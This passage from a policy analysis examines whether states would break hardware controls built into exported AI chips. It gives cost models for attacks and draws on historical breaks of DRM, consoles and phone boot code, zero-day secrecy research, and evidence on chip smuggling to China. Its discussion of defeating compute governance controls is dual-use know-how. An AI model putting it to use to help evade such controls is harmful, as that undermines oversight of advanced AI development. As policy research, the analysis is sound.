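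Nobody knows D for a real chip control. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that independent researchers have hardly tested the trusted execution environments on AI chips, and that tests of similar features on ordinary processors revealed many vulnerabilities. Formal certification would not establish D either, because ENISA expects testers to spend about three person-months on a new smartcard chip, and one of RAND's standard state operations could use 400 times as much labour.

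*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that without a major effort, which might mean replacing millions of chips, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair. This is partly because strengthening the security features can delay the whole AI chip, which chipmakers have commercial reasons to avoid. The study suggests putting verification in separate hardware, so that designers can concentrate on securing it.

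### Where the two claims meet

The model so far assumes that the state starts from nothing. Suppose instead that its earlier work on phones, smartcards and other hardware is worth A dollars of effort against the new control. Its best new spending is then

D × ln(B / D) − A

or zero if A is larger than the first term. In the main example, a capability worth $600 million would reduce new spending from $1.1 billion to about $500 million. A capability worth $1.1 billion would reduce it to nothing. The control would still fall at least 89% of the time.

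Supporters of the price claim in effect believe that A is large, while supporters of the provocation claim believe that it covers only a small part of the effort a state would want to make. Both groups could accept the same values for everything else in the model and agree that the control would probably be defeated, but still disagree about whether the mandate had caused much new effort.

A includes only what is useful against the new control, so a state's total spending on hardware attacks would overstate it. Under ENISA's rules, testers count the effort of developing a new attack technique until a date that the certification body sets. After that date, they treat the technique as available and count only the effort of applying it. By the same logic, A should grow as new methods become routine.

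### Shared flaws and separate secrets

Rohlf wants the cost of an attack to rise with every chip, so c must be high. The value of c depends largely on whether the chips share secrets or each hold their own.

In an example from ENISA, a card holds only its own keys, and its issuer cancels them within days of hearing that the card is missing. An attack that takes a week is then useless. If the card also held a key that the whole system relies on, an attack might be worthwhile even if it took a year. A regulator with a chip registry could similarly cancel the key of a chip it knew to be stolen, so the thief could no longer use that key to pass the chip off as properly located.

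Separate keys only protect against attackers who need to extract them. If a firmware flaw makes the chip sign a false report, the owner doesn't have to learn the key. Every chip with that firmware has the same flaw, so c is close to zero. A control can therefore have excellent key storage and still be cheap to defeat on a large scale.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss what determines whether a physical attack can be used on many chips: how often it succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. The success rate matters a great deal when failure ruins the chip. The average cost of each successfully unlocked chip is

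c = (k + (1 − s) × P) / s

where k is the cost of one attempt, s is its chance of success and P is the price of a ruined chip. If an attempt costs $2,000 and works 80% of the time on a $37,500 chip, c is about $11,900, and most of that is the cost of ruined chips. If it works only half the time, c rises to $41,500, and the attacker would do better to buy another chip. An enclosure that disables the chip when somebody opens it works partly by lowering s.

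Equipment also limits how quickly an attacker can unlock chips. If one workstation could unlock one chip a day, 450,000 chips would keep more than 1,200 workstations busy for a year. AI chips age quickly, so a slow attack may unlock chips that have already lost much of their value. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches.

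Chipmakers can also divide the prize by making chips less alike. Suppose the 450,000 chips came in three equal groups, each needing a separate break with a difficulty, D, of $500 million. The state should then spend about $550 million on each group, or $1.65 billion in all, and expect to unlock only 300,000 chips instead of 400,000. With nine groups, each prize would be no greater than D, and the state would spend nothing. Experience with one group would probably help the state break the next, so the benefit of dividing the chips would be smaller than these figures suggest.

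### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

James Petrie's September 2025 proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is meant to make physical attacks expensive on every chip. Thousands of "security blocks" scattered across the chip would each control a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

Each block would run its own version of the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe. The block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, and each new licence is valid only for a random number that the block has just generated. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

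Even 10,000 blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100. Attackers normally have the advantage because they need only one weakness, while the defender has to guard against all of them. Petrie argues that this design would reverse that advantage, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each alteration cost $10, disabling slightly more than half of 10,000 blocks would cost about $50,000, which is more than the chip is worth. Stealing keys from the chip wouldn't help either, because the main design stores only a public key there.

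Using many blocks makes a physical attack more work, but it doesn't make a mistake in their design harder to find. If all 10,000 blocks were copies of one circuit, a logical flaw in it could open every block on every chip. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none. A few kinds would have to store secrets, and these would be unique so that extracting one did not unlock many blocks. Mixing the blocks would limit the damage from any one mistake, but it would give designers more circuits to check.

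The private key that signs the licences is another shared weakness. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key. Chipmakers could also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock fewer of them.

Somebody who secretly altered the chip's design before manufacture might bypass all the blocks at once. Both F and c could then be low, since the attacker would mainly need to recruit or deceive a few people. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. The sample can reveal where the factory departed from the design, but the auditors must also spot any weakness already in the design. Petrie and Aarne warn that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out when a state under inspection helps to design the hardware. No chipmaker would invite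 a rival under export controls to help, but the rival could still try to recruit one of the chipmaker's engineers.

The design remains untested. Ansari classifies hardware off-switches as needing more research and development. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and, if faulty, stop legitimate use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a related kind of built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

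### How a broken control could be worse than none

A broken control does net harm only if it causes losses that the country imposing it would otherwise have avoided.

One such loss could come from the attackers. By the time they succeed, the state has a trained team, new equipment and techniques that may work on other hardware, including American chips with the same control. Petrie and Aarne mention that a state might use weaknesses in the control hardware to disrupt chips openly or to introduce errors that are hard to trace.

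These other uses also add to the prize. In the example where unlocking a chip was worth only $1,000, the state had $450 million to gain and spent nothing. If the new techniques were worth another $100 million against other targets, the search would become just worthwhile, and the state would spend about $48 million for a 9% chance of success. How much of the resulting harm to blame on the mandate depends on A, because a state that already had most of the capability would gain little new ability to attack other targets.

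Governments could lose more by relaxing other limits because they trust the control, as some supporters in the U.S. Congress hope they will.

In the earlier example of looser sales, a secret break raised the number of diverted chips from 1,000 a year to 5,000. Suppose only 200 would get through if the control held. The new policy then lets more chips through on average than the old one if the chance of a secret break exceeds one in six. If officials had kept the old limits and their other checks, the rival would have received at most about 1,000 chips a year even after breaking the control.

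That proviso matters because people who believe a false report may stop looking for the truth. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars so that they wrongly passed official tests.

Suppose inspectors visit 10% of sites each year, but cut this to 2% for sites whose chips all report the right location. A smuggler who can fake the reports is then five times less likely to get a visit than before the control existed. Inspectors could prevent this by continuing to visit some sites at random, whatever the chips report. Ansari also warns that a false sense of security could delay work on stronger controls.

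A control might also strengthen the incentive Vipra describes for a rival to replace the chips. The rival has a reason to invest in its own chip factories as soon as another government announces the control, before it knows whether the control can be broken. If it later breaks the control, it can use the foreign chips and still have the factories. The country that imposed the control may then have lost customers and future influence in exchange for a short delay.

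Huizenga's amendment to the American defence bill includes a partial safeguard. The commerce secretary would have to assess every year how well foreign chips compete with American ones. The secretary could waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not adequately addressed the supply of foreign chips. A waiver might win back some customers, but the rival would still have its factories.

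## How past protections were broken and how the breaks spread

Nobody has yet had to break a mandated control on an AI chip, so estimates of the difficulty are guesses. But companies and governments have put comparable limits on graphics cards, films, games consoles and telephones, and people have defeated many of them. These cases are evidence about whether a rival would need a national effort to break a chip control, and how the break might then spread.

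### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest case involves graphics cards from Nvidia, which also designs the leading AI chips. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded people for running calculations on their hardware. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and that Nvidia would sell separate cards to professional miners. The limiter affected only one use and served Nvidia's commercial interests, but like an off-switch, it restricted hardware that buyers owned and wanted to use freely.

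Nvidia itself was the first to defeat the mining limiter on its GeForce RTX 3060. The card went on sale on 25 February, and by 16 March Nvidia had released a driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, without the full restriction (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia said it had mistakenly included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver. Other sites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

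Nvidia's repair covered only cards shipped from mid-May, which would refuse the faulty driver. Earlier buyers could keep using it. Smith judged in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) that the limiter had otherwise largely held up, because it used several separate checks to spot mining. O'Gara and colleagues recommend similar layers of defence for chip controls, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

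In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to other gaming cards. Makers of mining software soon recovered up to 70% of full speed, and one program used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. A full break came about a year later, on 7 May 2022, when the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit from most affected cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports a test in which one card went from 77 million to almost 110 million mining calculations a second.

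No state took part, and the software makers seem to have worked separately. But NiceHash filled the role that a government has in the provocation claim, because it served many owners who each had too little at stake to pay for the search for a break themselves. At the time, the card that Tom's Hardware tested earned about $3.50 a day. The break accounted for roughly $1 of that, or some $130 in total by 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped rewarding mining. No owner would hire engineers to gain $130, but a company whose business is mining could spread the cost over all its customers.

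Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* notes that NiceHash released the tool without explaining how it worked, presumably to hinder a fix. The secrecy delayed Nvidia by less than three weeks, if at all. By 27 May a new driver had restored the limit, cutting an RTX 3060 from 46 million calculations a second to 25 million. Miners could keep the old driver, however, as Murtaza (2022) pointed out in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*. Two newer cards had a revised limiter, but NiceHash soon recovered 90% of their mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

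Criminals also targeted the limiter. In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including firmware details. TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reports that the group said it was selling a bypass and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia removed the limiter. It is unclear whether the bypass worked. But the theft resembles the attacks on chipmakers' source code that Rohlf expects from states, and criminal groups can evidently carry out such attacks too.

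Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022, when mining Ethereum was no longer possible. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) calls the limiter mostly meaningless. That is fair for its last months but probably too harsh for its first year, when mining was more profitable and the limiter still reduced the cards' mining speed. Nobody seems to have measured how many cards it kept miners from buying.

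The case gives some support to both claims about chip controls. The limiter provoked new work, since nobody had a reason to write software to defeat it before it existed. The people who did that work were already writing mining software, as we would expect if the price claim were true. There is no sign that ordinary commercial competition was too weak to defeat the limiter and that a government had to step in.

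### Discs, consoles and telephones

Older protections vary enormously in how long they lasted.

| Protection | Who published the first major break | Time from launch | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | A teenager and two anonymous collaborators | About 3 years | A new disc format |
| Original Xbox | A graduate student | Months | Changes to later consoles |
| Clipper chip | One researcher | About a year | None; the government gave up on the chip |
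| iPhone start-up code | One researcher | About 8 years | New chips only |
| Xbox One | One researcher | More than 12 years | Later models resist this break |

Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs without a licence. It relied on a key from a licensed player whose maker had protected it badly. The studios could leave a compromised key out of new discs, but researchers soon showed that the encryption was weak enough to expose other players' keys as well. Nobody could change the discs already sold. In 2000 a US court barred a hacker magazine from distributing the program, but copies had already spread across the internet. If several manufacturers implement a chip control using shared secrets, one careless manufacturer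 could cause it to fail in the same way.

Microsoft's first games console, the Xbox, came out in November 2001. According to RET2 (2023), hobbyists who wanted to run their own software examined it immediately, and over its lifetime they broke it in many ways. Within months Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, had recovered a secret key that the consoles shared. Microsoft changed later consoles, and hackers broke those too.

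The company's third console, the Xbox One, lasted far longer. It went on sale in 2013, and its first major hack came in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented it at a conference (Pure Xbox, 2026). TechSpot (2026) calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The hack affects start-up code fixed in the chip, so Microsoft can't correct the flaw in consoles it has already sold. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says the attack works only on the original model and requires physical changes to each console.

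A control on AI chips that held for 12 years would outlast the chips' usefulness for advanced work. The Xbox also gives some reason to worry less that early, weak controls would train the attackers, since Microsoft's engineers had the same years of practice and seem to have learned more from them. It is less clear how the console would have fared against a state, because nobody knows how hard skilled teams tried to break it, and a games console is worth much less to an intelligence service than a data centre full of AI chips.

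The need to alter each device separately also protects AI chips less than it protects consoles. Suppose the work took a technician four hours at $50 an hour and used $50 of parts. That $250 would be half the launch price of an Xbox One but less than 1% of the price of a $37,500 AI chip. Altering 2,400 chips would cost $600,000 and occupy about five technicians for a year. Ansari argues that altering chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a state. That is probably right if every chip needs work in a semiconductor laboratory, but a physical attack that a trained technician can repeat would scale quite well.

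Of these past protections, the Clipper chip was the closest in purpose to a mandated chip control. The US government introduced it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years. Blaze found the flaw as an independent expert in the US, so no foreign government had to organise the work.

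The iPhone case is the most worrying for chip controls because it concerned a root of trust. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published a flaw in the first code an iPhone runs. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* explains that the flaw affected models from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X and let anyone holding the phone run their own code as it started. Apple could not fix the flaw with an update because the vulnerable code is part of the silicon. The flaw did not affect Apple's two newest generations of processor at the time.

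The flaw alone did not open everything on the phone. Apple had designed the Secure Enclave, the security module over which CNAS and Rohlf disagree, with such a failure in mind. According to Trail of Bits, putting the phone into a debugging state makes the module change a key, after which nobody can read the owner's data. A similar response could protect a location check, since a chip that lost its key could no longer sign valid replies. It would do little for an off-switch enforced by start-up code, because the chip's owner wants its computing power and does not need the key to use it.

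In 2025, academic researchers used inexpensive equipment to defeat the confidential-computing protections of widely used server processors to which they had physical access.

### What the public record leaves out

None of these breaks required a state's involvement, and few of the people behind them had a state's reasons for secrecy. Hobbyists wanted to run their own software, researchers wanted recognition, and NiceHash wanted customers. People who benefit from publishing a break usually do so, which is why these breaks are widely known.

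If an intelligence service had defeated the same protections earlier, it would have kept quiet, so the times in the table are upper limits on how long the protections lasted. Trail of Bits thought it would not be surprising if Cellebrite, a company that extracts data from phones, was already using the iPhone flaw. The attackers in Operation Triangulation used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips for years before Kaspersky noticed.

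The same bias makes breaks look more likely to spread than they are. DeCSS spread widely because its creators put it online. A state would first have to decide whether it wanted its break to spread, and that would depend largely on how the chipmaker could respond.

### Patching and replacing chips

A patch helps only if it is installed. Nvidia's new driver could restore the mining limit, but miners had no reason to install it. CNAS proposes solving this by making chips stop working unless their firmware is up to date. That requirement would have worked against NiceHash's customers, unless they had broken it too. It would not have fixed the iPhone, where the flaw was in the component that checks the rest of the software.

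Replacing flawed chips is slower, and the maker may resist it. When the iPhone flaw became public, Apple was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. Trail of Bits expected Apple to keep selling it without a fix, because a fix would require changing how the chip was made and Apple had not reissued the iPhone 4 after a similar flaw in 2010. An AI chipmaker with a long queue of customers would also be tempted to keep selling flawed chips.

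Under export controls, a government could refuse licences for the vulnerable model until the chipmaker corrected the design, a remedy that Apple's customers lacked. The chips the rival already had would stay unlocked, but it could get more only through smugglers who bought them from existing owners. The chipmaker would lose sales of a current product until it finished the correction.

Chipmakers may also have commercial reasons to fix some flaws. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already offer private AI services that rely on trusted execution environments, which some chip controls would also use. If customers pay for privacy, companies have a financial reason to repair the hardware that provides it. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing that hardware the biggest remaining problem. Commercial demand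 would help less with flaws that only a chip's owner could exploit, because those flaws don't threaten an ordinary customer who owns the chip.

### Keeping a break secret or sharing it

A government that knows of a flaw in foreign software usually wants to use it against other people's computers. If it uses the flaw too widely, somebody notices, the software's maker issues a patch and the victims install it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes how the US government must choose whether to keep such a flaw for its own operations or tell the maker and lose the chance to use it. Officials therefore need to know how likely others are to find the same flaw and use it against Americans.

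The choice is different with a chip control because the people using the break own the chips. They will not install a patch unless the chip requires it. If the break also defeats forced updates, they can keep using it on the chips they already have, even after it is discovered.

Suppose a state holds 450,000 chips with a broken off-switch, all useful for another four years, and 20,000 of them are in military data centres. If the state keeps the break for the military, the other side never notices and the 20,000 chips run for the full four years. If it shares the break with every owner, the other side finds out after a year and disables all the chips through a repair. By sharing, the military loses 60,000 chip-years of computing and everyone else gains 430,000. Secrecy is better only if a year of work from a military chip is worth more than about seven times a year of work from a civilian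 chip.

If the repair cannot reach the chips already in the country, the military loses nothing by sharing the break, and sharing is clearly the better choice for those chips. The state's only remaining reason for secrecy is to protect its supply of future chips. Smugglers reportedly delivered 140,000 chips in 2024. If vulnerable chips were arriving at that rate every year, revealing the break could end the supply. A patient government might therefore keep the break secret while vulnerable chips were still coming in, then release it to companies once a new design or a tighter embargo had stopped them.

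This makes the last step of the provocation claim more plausible for hardware flaws than for firmware flaws, but it also suggests that sharing might come late, when the chips would be older and worth less to the companies that received the break.

A government could try to share a break while keeping the method secret by giving companies a tool without explaining how it works, as NiceHash did. Anyone, including Nvidia, could download NiceHash's software, whereas a state could send its own technicians to a few large data centres and keep every copy under guard. But unlocking most of a country's smuggled chips would involve many engineers and managers, any of whom might talk. Sharing the break with just two or three leading companies would bring much of the economic benefit with far less risk of exposure.

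### How long secret flaws last

The best evidence on how long a government can expect to keep a flaw to itself comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study of 207 exploits, or working ways to use a flaw, that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. RAND treated the group as a stand-in for a state. According to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*, many of the group's members had worked for states, and the group had supplied exploits to states.

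On average, a flaw remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. That share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years.

If a break for a chip control lasted as long on average, with a constant risk of exposure, it would have a 56% chance of remaining secret for four years. A generation of AI chips remains useful for the most advanced work for about that long after its successor appears, so relying on secrecy would be a reasonable bet.

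Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, disputed RAND's figure and put the average lifespan nearer one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Brown's experience was more recent than much of RAND's data, and Brown argued that the security industry had grown rapidly. Ablon also cautioned that RAND's results apply only to similar collections of flaws.

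Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises another limitation. The study counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of government secrecy mostly worry about rival intelligence services that find the same flaw and also stay silent. This limitation matters less for chip controls, because a state hiding a break mainly worries that the chipmaker will find the flaw, and a chipmaker that finds one will normally fix it publicly, though it could do so quietly.

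Using public reports, Herr and colleagues found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone system, although the Android data covered only 2016 and 2017. These percentages are not directly comparable with RAND's, because Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among flaws already reported to the maker, while RAND followed flaws that their finders were keeping secret.

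More than 60% of second discoveries of flaws in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. One explanation is that researchers tend to look in the same places at the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software used across the internet, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other. A state's method of breaking a chip control might similarly go undiscovered for years while few outsiders studied the control, then be found quickly once more of them did. The public prize that CNAS proposes for finding flaws in AI chips could therefore expose breaks that a state was saving for later, as well as improve the next design.

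Both studies used data from before AI systems could cheaply search software for flaws, so firmware flaws will probably be found sooner now than these figures suggest.

Keeping a stock of working breaks also costs money. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that the Marine Corps would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working cyber weapons, or $5 million to $15 million a year per weapon. Much of the difficulty is that targets keep changing. Phone software, for example, received a minor update every 20 days on average.

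A smuggled chip is much easier to keep unlocked if its owner refuses updates. The RAND findings reproduced in Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* include flaws nicknamed "zombies", which attackers can still use in old versions of a product after the maker has changed the latest one. Such a flaw would be enough for a state with a large stock of old chips. The state would have to pay for new research only when it wanted to unlock the next generation.

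### When a secret leaks

A government can also lose control of a break without deciding to share it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the NSA. The WannaCry ransomware used one of these tools to spread around the world in May, and the NotPetya attack did the same in June. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites both attacks as a reminder that criminals and others can exploit the flaws governments rely on. According to FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017), the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks disclosures had already drawn attention to US intelligence agencies' stockpiling of flaws.

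The leak also gave outsiders a rare look at flaws an intelligence agency had kept secret. Herr and colleagues note that it contained five serious flaws, and that others had previously discovered only one of them. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism because nobody knows how much of the NSA's stock of flaws the leak represented.

If a state's break for a chip control leaked, smugglers and small companies that the state had left out would get it for free. Owners of smuggled chips would avoid any patch they could, unlike the victims of WannaCry, who wanted Microsoft's patch but had been slow to install it. A leaked break could therefore stay useful for the rest of the chips' working lives. The leak would also reveal the flaw to the chipmaker, so the state would gain nothing by keeping quiet and might as well help its own companies use the break properly.

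## How China has responded to chip controls so far

No country yet requires controls built into the AI chips it exports, so China has never had to react to them. But it has faced American export bans since 2022 and a public debate about chip controls since at least January 2024. What its companies and officials have done in those years shows where they direct their effort when the United States restricts access to chips.

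### Counting the smuggled chips

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites. The number probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of the chips were faster than the H100, so together they have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total for AI.

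Epoch AI counted the chips in two ways. One count starts with chips that leave the legal supply chain. The researchers added up the chips in cases alleged by indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it for undetected schemes. They assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

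The other count is based on the dealers who resell the chips in China, where such sales are legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was equal to 530,000 H100s in the first count and 700,000 in the dealer count, and the published estimate blends the two.

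Both counts rely on some of the same journalism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The dealer count also follows the model that CNAS (2025) used to estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, so the similarity between Epoch AI's total and earlier totals is not independent confirmation.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $37,500 per chip, the difference would buy about 85,000 chips. Some of the difference may be innocent, since countries can record the same shipment differently.

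*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips. The article appeared in December 2026, so it may count most of another year's shipments.

Smuggling also seems to respond quickly to American policy. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times found that smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months. After the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, at least at first, according to Epoch AI. Dealers could have made both adjustments without direction from the Chinese government.

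### The routes

C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, mapped several routes into China for restricted chips in a September 2026 report by Kondi. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers with no credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

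Other chips may travel through companies whose real owners are hard to identify. Kondi gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. The 50 shipments were worth about 0.3% of that. In Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips. A location check that exposed only a few very large buyers could therefore disrupt much of the known trade, but those buyers would also have the most money to spend on defeating it.

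The Chinese military appears to use ordinary traders too. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies involved in supplying restricted Nvidia chips. Many of these records named Nvidia products openly. Costello concludes that the export bans caused friction and shortages but did not stop the purchases.

These cases fit the claim about price, since buyers got around the bans by paying middlemen. But the chips themselves had no built-in control to defeat, so neither a smuggler nor a state had any reason to send them to a laboratory first.

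### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful until November 2026. Investigators want to know whether it also sent chips to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for none of the other 50,000 having gone to China.

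In October 2023 the United States extended its chip ban to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Megaspeed's ownership passed three weeks later from a holding company owned by an executive, Alice Huang, to a new company in Singapore. Within four days Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then won Alibaba as a customer, received billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. According to a letter published by Senator Cotton's office, American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

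In written testimony for a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also described Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software as a way to help detect smuggling and argued that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Under questioning, Huang conceded to the committee's chair, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that Huang had spent years insisting there was no evidence of this. The Council on Foreign Relations complains that Huang still would not or could not tell senators how many chips went to Megaspeed.

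A working location check would have partly answered that question. A chip in a box has no power and cannot reply to a server, so the regulator would have had to make Megaspeed install its chips by a deadline or show them to an inspector.

The case also includes an allegation of espionage, though the public evidence for it is much weaker. American officials reportedly suspect that Alice Huang, with whom Jensen Huang has admitted an affair, worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. Jensen Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information, and Nvidia's board has said it has no reason to believe that company secrets or national security information leaked.

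CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) cautions that the allegations do not prove that any technology was transferred, and that even an attempted intelligence operation would not prove it. Such an operation also would not show an attempt to break a chip control, because an intelligence service could want a contact close to Nvidia for many other reasons, such as securing a supply of chips or learning about American policy.

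### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without bringing them into China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

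Renting chips abroad gets around a location check without breaking it. A chip in Malaysia correctly reports that it is in Malaysia, no matter who is using it. To stop this, a government has to restrict who can rent the chips or what they can use them for.

The American rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a data centre to get a licence if it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

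A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting from many data centres. Ten sites with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500. The rule treats data centres as one if their operators link them to share work, but a customer who divides the work among unrelated operators will be harder to spot. Specialists consulted by Tang and Tran noted that if a company could split a job across about ten clusters, regulators might need to set their thresholds ten times lower. That would mean monitoring many more innocent customers.

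The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effects. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that limits on overseas access could delay some Chinese model releases. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on, according to the summary of a podcast by Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*. Companies in that position will look for another source of computing power. Tang and Tran warned in February that tighter limits on renting could increase smuggling.

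### Building chips at home

China's largest known effort has been to make foreign chips unnecessary. Its main state chip fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion yuan, and a third in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan (roughly $47 billion). Local governments and companies have spent more.

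The fund is eight years older than the AI chip bans, so the bans did not start the drive for domestic chips. The bans may have strengthened it, since the fund's third round was about two-thirds larger than the second. But China might have spent more anyway as AI made chips more important.

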